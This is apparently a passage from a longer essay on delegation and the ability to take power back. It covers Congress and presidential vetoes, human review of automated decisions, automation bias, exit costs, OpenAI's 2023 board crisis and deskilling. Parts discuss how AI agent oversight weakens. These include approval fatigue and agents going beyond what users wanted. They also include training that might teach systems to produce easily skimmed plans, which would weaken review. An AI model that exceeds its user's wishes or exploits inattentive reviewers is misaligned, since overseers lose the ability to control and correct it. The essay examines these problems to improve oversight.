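A president can also veto the repeal of a delegation in the last row, but has no personal stake in doing so. The second row was already in doubt when Diedrich wrote, because the Supreme Court seemed ready to let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. If presidents can dismiss those officials at will, the agencies' powers move to the first row without a vote by Congress.

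Diedrich wants judges to consider how hard a power would be to take back, among other factors, when deciding whether delegating it is constitutional. Dreeben and colleagues object that judges would have to predict politics, for example whether Congress would risk a shutdown over a particular power. This objection is strong against forecasting case by case but weaker against using the table, since a judge can see whether a law has a time limit without guessing how anyone will vote.

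### Power regained, or only pressure

Dreeben and colleagues also dispute the premise. They argue that Congress has more tools than Gorsuch acknowledges, and they collect cases in which it recovered or restrained a delegated power. What Congress achieved varies a good deal among these cases.

The National Emergencies Act is the best example of power regained by law. The House passed it by 388 votes to 5, and President Ford signed it. Congress also repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations of war against Iraq in a defence bill that Trump signed in December 2025. The bill passed by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, enough to override a veto. But it covered a whole year's defence policy, so the votes don't show that two-thirds of either chamber would have voted to override a veto of the repeal alone. The wars were also long over. Trump did give up some power, since his first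 administration had cited the 2002 authorisation when it killed an Iranian general in 2020, but far less than if he had surrendered his tariffs.

In 2023 Congress voted to end the national emergency over Covid-19, and President Biden signed the resolution. He could have blocked it with a veto, because the House had passed it by 229 to 197, short of the two-thirds needed to override. But he had already announced that the emergency would end about a month after the date he signed. In Barry's terms, Congress was lucky, because the president already planned to do what it wanted.

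Congress has sometimes used its control of funding to restrict a president who resisted, even when it lacked the votes to override him. One of Kavanaugh's examples is a 1973 law that cut off funds for American combat in Indochina. Nixon had vetoed an earlier version that would have stopped the bombing of Cambodia at once, and the House had failed to override him. Members then threatened to attach the ban to bills that the government needed to stay open, and Nixon accepted a deadline of 15 August. In 2011 President Obama objected to limits on moving prisoners out of Guantanamo Bay, but he signed the spending bill containing them because he didn't want funding to lapse. The prison was still open when he left office.

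Such a restriction works only if officials obey it. In the 1980s Congress barred the Reagan administration from funding the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but White House staff secretly sent them profits from selling weapons to Iran. Congress had used its legal power, but officials disobeyed it, just as the palace guards disobeyed the ruler when they kept out the new minister.

Two of the other cases show pressure on the administration but no return of power to Congress. The first Trump administration wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and the law required the Commerce Secretary to report planned questions to Congress. The reason he gave didn't match his department's records. The mismatch helped the states that sued, but a court, rather than Congress, stopped the question, and Congress's delegation of the census didn't change. In 2026 Democrats refused to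 fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on immigration enforcement. Funding lapsed for 76 days, the longest shutdown of any agency, and Democrats got none of the limits. Dreeben and colleagues fairly call this "real friction", but the administration kept all its powers, which gives it good reason to wait out another shutdown.

The cases support Gorsuch when a president values the power and doesn't need Congress to fund its use. They support Kavanaugh when the president needs money by a certain date and the public would blame the White House for a lapse.

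### The Canada tariffs

On 11 February 2026, nine days before the Supreme Court's ruling, the House voted 219 to 211 for a resolution to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Desrochers and Hill (2026) reported that six Republicans voted for it and one Democrat voted against it, and that Trump threatened Republican defectors in a post just before the vote closed. Fortune (2026) called the vote one of the first times the Republican House had confronted Trump over a signature policy.

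The House measure was a joint resolution, so Trump could veto it. The Senate had passed a similar one in 2025 but still had to take up the House's version, and The Washington Times (2026) called a veto certain. With 430 members voting, an override would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution got. The Court's ruling then removed the legal basis for the tariffs, so the resolution had little left to undo.

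This is close to what Gorsuch described. Each chamber had at some point voted against the Canada tariffs, but they stayed until importers won in court. Even then, Congress didn't take back any power, because the Court held that Congress had never given it away. If two justices in the majority had read the word "regulate" differently, the president would have had the power, and Congress would have needed those 68 votes.

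Kavanaugh had predicted that the ruling might not constrain presidents much, since other laws also authorise tariffs. The Federalist (2026) reported that on the day of the ruling Trump announced a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under one of these laws, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Tariffs under that section cannot exceed 15% and expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Trump could still impose tariffs alone, but Congress could end them by doing nothing until they expired.

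### The Iran war

Trump began the war with Iran in 2026 without asking Congress, which had never delegated the power to start it. Members who wanted to stop the war still needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto, just as they would have if Congress had delegated that power. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets Congress order troops out of hostilities by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but since *Chadha* most lawyers have doubted that such an order is binding. Congress passed a joint resolution over an earlier confrontation with Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed it.

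The House passed a concurrent resolution against the new war on 3 June by 215 votes to 208 (Al Jazeera, *US Senate votes to pass Iran war powers resolution*). The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour (Michigan Public, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). It was the Senate's tenth attempt to stop the war, and the first time both chambers had adopted a resolution of this kind. Gregory Meeks, the House Democrat who sponsored the resolution, insisted that it was binding. The White House replied that it had no legal force and had passed only because two Republicans were absent (Al-Monitor, 2026). The claim about the absences is correct, because two more votes against would have made the result 50 to 50, and a tied measure fails.

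At a lunch with Republican senators the next day, Trump called those who had voted against the war "losers" and argued with Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, one of the four. Cassidy had already lost his primary to a challenger Trump endorsed, so Trump had little left to threaten him with. That afternoon the vice president briefed Cassidy on the war at the White House. Shortly before midnight the Senate rejected a separate, nearly identical resolution, 47 to 50. Cassidy voted no. Rand Paul of Kentucky, another of the four, voted "present", saying he wanted to give the president more room to negotiate peace. These details come from PBS News' *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026).

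The Senate was almost evenly split on both days, and attendance mattered as much as Trump's anger. If Cassidy and Paul had voted on Wednesday as they did on Tuesday, the count would have been 49 to 49, and the resolution would still have failed. Wednesday's vote did not cancel Tuesday's resolution, which both chambers had already adopted. Its main effect was to show the president, and presumably Iran, that the Senate majority against the war wouldn't last.

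Dreeben and colleagues quote Justice Robert Jackson's view that opposition strong enough to pass a concurrent resolution would probably force a change of policy anyway. That prediction did badly after the Iran vote, which is a fair test of it. A month later fighting was increasing, and the House passed another concurrent resolution by 214 to 208, according to CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026). On 24 September the Senate rejected a further attempt by 50 to 49, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

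Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that a resolution without the force of law can still have legal effects. A court might, for example, apply another of Jackson's ideas, from a 1952 case, that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. But judges have usually avoided ruling on whether a war is lawful, so a member of Congress would be unwise to count on this.

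When the members elected in November 2026 take their seats in January, overriding a veto will still require senators from the president's own party, because no party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s. Congress can refuse money without them. ABC7 Chicago's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026) noted in June that the administration now needed Congress to fund the war, and the House majority that voted against the war in July was large enough to reject a funding request. Its members would have had to vote against paying for troops already in combat, which is much harder to defend to voters than voting for a resolution that everyone expects the president to ignore.

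## Human approval of automated decisions

Members of Congress who opposed the tariffs on Canada knew what they wanted to stop but didn't have the votes. An official who approves a computer's recommendations can usually reject any of them with one click, without facing a presidential veto, but may not know which ones to reject.

Sign-off is a person's approval of a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Organisations use it mainly to catch mistakes. A benefits office might use software to work out who has been overpaid but have a clerk approve each demand for repayment. The clerk may know that a claimant was in hospital during the month the software flagged. Sign-off also gives the claimant someone to argue with and the office someone to hold responsible, even if the clerk approves demands without reading them.

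### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, because the article does not cover decisions that a person actually makes.

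The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. It reasoned that otherwise the rules wouldn't cover the agency, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

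In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered the agency's real authority rather than just the lender's formal authority. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. An agency whose customers often lend to people with poor scores might therefore win a similar case.

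*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

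Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. In July 2026 the EU postponed its start date for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

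In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act is wrong to put the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias on the company that builds the system, or at least wrong to put it on that company alone. The builder controls the screen and the instructions, but the company that uses the system controls the workload, the training and what happens to a reviewer who makes a mistake, all of which also affect how much people defer to the machine. They fear that builders will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning.

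In Britain, since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In draft guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, expects reviewers to be active and trained and does not count the people who designed the system, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation.

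The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. British law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from a few exceptions. It now allows most of them if people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The remaining restrictions mainly protect sensitive data, such as health records.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services than for other organisations, which have to show that a person was meaningfully involved. The intelligence services' decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could reject every recommendation but never opens one would be enough to satisfy this rule.

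### What reviewers have done

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which largely determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

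The American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims where the diagnosis wasn't one it accepted for the treatment, and its doctors then signed the refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said the process covered inexpensive, routine procedures that patients had already received, and helped it pay doctors faster. Nobody can assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, though the kind of claims involved may explain why Cigna saw little need for a careful reading.

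A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and encouraged them to release those with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges at first changed how they set bail, but that the number of defendants released rose only slightly. The judges then gradually returned to their old habits. People who keep the right to overrule a machine do sometimes use it, although overruling it more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

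More recent evidence comes from a 2026 ICO report on how more than 30 British employers used automated tools to recruit staff. The main finding, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), was that most of these employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, when in practice the tools were making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered for the review, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. They are too few to show how common the problem is, but companies that volunteer to talk to their regulator are probably not the most careless ones.

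Surveys are much more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% said they checked it significantly and 2% reported no oversight. It also notes that 1% of British businesses reported making automated decisions in 2024, and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings cast doubt on that inference, because those employers would also have described their tools as decision support.

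Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, by default asks its user for permission before it runs most commands or changes a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. The company responded by letting a second AI model decide many of them. This model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic gave no matching figure for human users, so it is hard to tell which reviewer is better. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how well users catch such cases, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

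### Why reviewers approve

Volume alone can make a real review impossible. A reviewer who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has just under 29 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes a little under ten minutes, the reviewer can read about 50 and has to approve the other 950 on trust. This may be sensible if the machine is usually right, as it was for the garden-centre owner who approved her manager's sites. AI agents add to the reading by producing plans, reasoning and records of tool use, often faster than anyone can follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that sets in when users repeatedly have to give approval.

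Reviewers with few cases may hurry as well. A coding agent that needs permission stops until the user answers, and the same user wants the program finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and dropping targets that reward reviewers for volume. A company that automated decisions to save time may not want to do either.

Automation bias affects even people who have time to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when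 the suggestion was wrong.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. So as a machine makes fewer errors, its reviewer may miss a larger share of them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the resulting gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They suggest that serious failures may be too rare to correct this gap, but they propose a framework and don't measure how common the gap is.

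People who see the machine's answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's answer with an explanation, but they liked these designs least. Answering first also means doing the whole job, so an office that required it for all 1,000 decisions would save little labour and gain little from the software beyond a second opinion.

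A reviewer may see an error and still let it through to avoid blame. Suppose the reviewer thinks the machine is wrong with probability p. The reviewer gets blame C for overruling the machine when it was right, and blame c for approving its decision when it was wrong. Usually c is smaller, because the reviewer can point to the machine. The expected blame is p × c for approving and (1 − p) × C for overruling, so a reviewer who cares only about blame will overrule the machine when p is greater than C/(C + c). If C is 9 and c is 1, the reviewer has to be more than 90% sure that the machine is wrong, compared with more than 50% if C and c are equal.

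This may also help explain what happened in Kentucky, where judges probably risked more blame for following a recommendation to release than for overruling it. A judge who releases a defendant on a computer's recommendation may face angry headlines if the defendant commits a crime, but few people will notice a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily. A fairly small doubt would then be enough for the judge to overrule a recommendation to release.

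The ICO advised in 2019 that organisations shouldn't penalise reviewers for overruling a system (Data Protection Report, 2019). This would reduce C, but a reviewer who faces no blame either way has no reason to read the file. Employers also have to penalise careless approval, which requires a way to detect it.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The policies still reassure the public, so governments can adopt algorithms that would otherwise meet more resistance. When an algorithm causes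 harm, the blame falls on the clerk who approved its output, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

Green would require an agency to justify the system before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then approve or reject the plan.

One reply is that a rule gives regulators something to enforce. Without a law that made human involvement matter, the ICO could not have told employers that their reviewers weren't meaningfully involved. But by the time the ICO intervened, the employers were already using the tools on real applicants, which Green wants to prevent. Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the oversight requirement and improve it. They would read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and have technical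 standards refer to current research. They warn that pushing too hard against the bias might lead reviewers to reject good recommendations, which would also harm the people affected.

Green's argument seems strongest where adding a reviewer removes some other protection. Under Article 22, an organisation can escape the prohibition if it can pass off a nominal reviewer as a real one, so it has an incentive to create the appearance of oversight. The SCHUFA ruling and Britain's "meaningful" test both reduce this incentive, but the rule for Britain's intelligence services does not.

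Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight can get worse over time even if the reviewer starts out competent, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more work a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing, and then relies more on confident wording when deciding what to approve. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, they may teach the system to produce plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the next round of review.

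The paper answers several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act partway through a long plan. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. A third is that well-trained AI won't need overseers. They reply that training which relies on human ratings will suffer if the raters stop paying attention. This is a good answer for systems that learn from such ratings, but a weaker one for systems that don't.

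Research on aviation and other automated work supports Bainbridge's point well. The paper's evidence about AI agents is weaker and comes more from developers' accounts of their own boredom and early studies of people who use chatbots to write. The paper presents the feedback loop as a prediction.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. Or they may have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work that went wrong more often.

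### Two offices with the same override rate

An organisation cannot judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the machine. Suppose an office uses a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong. Its only reviewer properly reads 50, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. On average, those 50 include one error, so the reviewer overrules the machine once a day, a rate of 0.1%.

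A second office uses a much better system that makes one error in 1,000 decisions. Its twenty reviewers read every decision and catch every error, so their override rate is also 0.1%. In general, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, assuming they never reject a correct decision. That is 2% × 5% in the first office and 0.1% × 100% in the second.

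To tell the offices apart, a manager can hide 20 known errors among each day's decisions and count how many the reviewers find.

| | One hurried reviewer | Twenty careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors per 1,000 decisions | 20 | 1 |
| Share of decisions properly read | 5% | 100% |
| Real errors caught | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate, leaving out planted errors | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Real errors that take effect | 19 | 0 |
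| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 1 | 20 |

The hurried reviewer has only about an 8% chance of finding three or more of the 20 planted errors on a given day. If reviewers find real errors as easily as planted ones, the manager can also estimate how many real errors the machine makes by dividing the number of real errors caught by the share of planted errors caught. This gives 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 for the first office and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the second. With only about one real error caught per day, the first estimate will vary a lot from day to day, so the manager should collect results for at least a few weeks.

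Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that employers could give reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. Without planted errors, a fall in disagreement is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be tired or the agent may have improved. Similarly, the Polish clerks' low rate of changes fits the theory that they deferred to the computer, but it doesn't show how many wrong results they let through.

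The test works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose all 20 planted errors are obvious, such as a birth date in 1890, but 18 of the 20 real errors require a careful reading. A reviewer who skims would catch every planted error but only 2 of the real ones, so the test would show a 100% catch rate when the real rate is 10%. A manager also cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

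Planting errors to test reviewers is difficult when nobody knows the right answer, as is the case for many decisions. A manager can plant a claim with the wrong policy number, but it is harder to plant a job applicant whom the company should certainly have interviewed. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar problem for courts, which would struggle to prove automation bias without knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

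Planting errors may also make reviewers better at finding them. In the second office, the 20 planted errors raise the number of errors from 1 a day to 21, and the luggage experiment suggests that people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The reviewers might do worse if the test stopped, which is a reason to run it permanently, as some airports do by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, particularly if their pay depends on catching them. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this and about employers using the results for surveillance.

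A reviewer who rejects everything would find every planted error, so the manager also has to check how reviewers treat correct decisions. The office also needs a reliable way to withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approves, or someone will receive a wrongful demand for money because of the test.

Even a reviewer who passes all of this may only be able to block one decision at a time. If the reviewer in the first office found that the software was wrong in 1 case in 50, it might be sensible to switch it off. But that would leave 1,000 decisions a day for people to make, and the office has only one reviewer.

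## When removing the delegate costs too much

The office with the hurried reviewer could switch off its faulty software this afternoon, and nobody would disobey the order. But it would need nineteen more staff by tomorrow morning to do the work properly. Until it found them, most people would get no decision, which may be worse than getting decisions that are occasionally wrong.

The exit cost is what a principal loses by removing its delegate, including the cost of replacing the delegate's work. A rational principal removes a delegate only if it would gain more than the exit cost, so a delegate who knows that cost can take advantage of the principal up to that amount and keep the job.

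### A contract that gets harder to cancel

Suppose a city hires a company to run its water billing, under a contract that the city can cancel at any time without penalty. In year one, the trained staff who used to handle billing still work for the city in other departments, and the old software still runs. Taking the service back would cost 2 million. By year five, the staff have retired or found other jobs, and nobody maintains the software. Taking the service back would now cost 40 million: 12 million for recruiting and training, 18 million for a new system, and 10 million in bills that went uncollected during the changeover.

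If the company starts padding its charges, the city should tolerate up to 2 million in padding in year one and up to 40 million in year five, even though the contract has not changed.

Those figures cover all the padding the city expects from now on. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 2 million a year is worth 40 million today, so the yearly limits look like this:

| | Year one | Year five |
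|---|---|---|
| Exit cost | 2 million | 40 million |
| Padding per year that a far-sighted city tolerates | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Padding per year that a mayor tolerates who looks only two years ahead | 1 million | 20 million |

In year five the company can take as much each year as removing it would once have cost. It can keep doing this because money the city has already lost is no reason to leave. After thirty years the company will have taken 60 million, more than the exit cost, without ever giving the city a good reason to cancel. The last row excludes interest and applies to a mayor who would pay the whole exit cost now and leave most of the savings to a successor.

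The company has to guess the city's exit cost, and it loses the contract if it guesses too high. A city with ten similar contracts might also cancel one at a loss to keep the other nine companies honest. The cost also depends on how the city takes back control. Handing the work to a rival that can hire the company's own clerks may cost far less than 40 million. Refusing to pay one padded invoice costs almost nothing, unless the company responds by threatening to walk away.

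### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company that capped its investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, and the mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit took priority over profit, as the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 recounts in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2023 the board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four votes were enough to dismiss him. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no vote.

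On 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of its directors, told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. The announcement gave the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a phrase quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

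The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon tried to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.

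Much of what people have learned since comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports these accounts. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

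Two of the people who supplied the case against Altman also signed the letter demanding his return. Both later said they signed because they wanted to save the company.

The board met the first two of the five requirements for practical capacity by noticing a problem and reaching a decision. It partly met the third. Altman left office, and the employees who threatened to resign disobeyed no order, unlike the palace guards who turned away the new minister. But Murati, the board's own interim chief executive, worked to undo its decision. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

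The board could not meet the fourth requirement, managing without the delegate, because more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave with him. Microsoft's offer made it easy for them to leave and made their departure a ruinous prospect for the board.

The directors disagreed about what counted as ruin. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that executives had told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would defeat its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since the board's duty was to the mission and it could have judged the company worth sacrificing. But the employees would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say over it.

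Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted. She may be right, though she has an interest in saying so. Signing a letter is also much easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many of the 700 who signed would have left if the board had held out for another month.

Some people attribute the failure to poor preparation. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo was 52 pages long, but he had taken many of its claims from Murati without checking them with the others involved. The board had no permanent successor ready and gave the staff almost no evidence. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

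The directors had a reason to keep quiet, however. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. Consulting Microsoft or the senior staff would have risked Altman finding out. Sir John Kerr had the same worry about Gough Whitlam and also kept quiet before dismissing him, but Kerr had a replacement who could get the budget through the Senate that afternoon. OpenAI's board could at least have found a successor who supported its decision, and it could have prepared a fuller explanation for the staff.

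It is less clear that a few more weeks of preparation would have been enough. Employees expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many thought the sale depended on Altman. The board would have had to persuade them that they could do as well without him, while Microsoft was offering them jobs with him.

### How the ability to do the work decays

The city in the billing example lost its ability to do the work when its staff left, but people who stay can also lose the ability. Bainbridge's point about unprepared operators comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to handle whatever the machine can't, and that work takes more skill than routine operation.

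Bainbridge observed that manual control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge that people seldom use also becomes harder to recall. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to find out, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

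Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors won't have done. An organisation can therefore automate for a decade, find that its staff still cope well in emergencies, and lose that ability when those staff retire. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

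Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off more and more of the automation. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) also found some loss of hand control. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots.

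For a principal that wants to take work back, thinking skills may matter more than routine ones. A manager might still be able to fill in every form but no longer know which cases need attention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first evidence of this kind from everyday medicine. It studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported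 that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors may have spent less time on each examination because the clinics were busier.

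The result is harder to interpret because, even with the AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had it. Perhaps their own attention had declined by more than the AI could make up. The later patients may also simply have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the AI.

Two other studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they gave it up, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors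 did better while they had AI and weren't measurably worse afterwards than at the start. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports no decline in detection over three years in examinations without AI at a Japanese hospital that had installed it in half its rooms.

Neither study is a straightforward replication. When researchers tested them, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist but wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. In Japan, three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish result as only an early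 signal, which seems right.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, many of them without AI. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a hospital that stops training people to work without it. In the billing example, most of the extra 38 million comes from losing the people and the system, and would arise even if the remaining staff had forgotten nothing.

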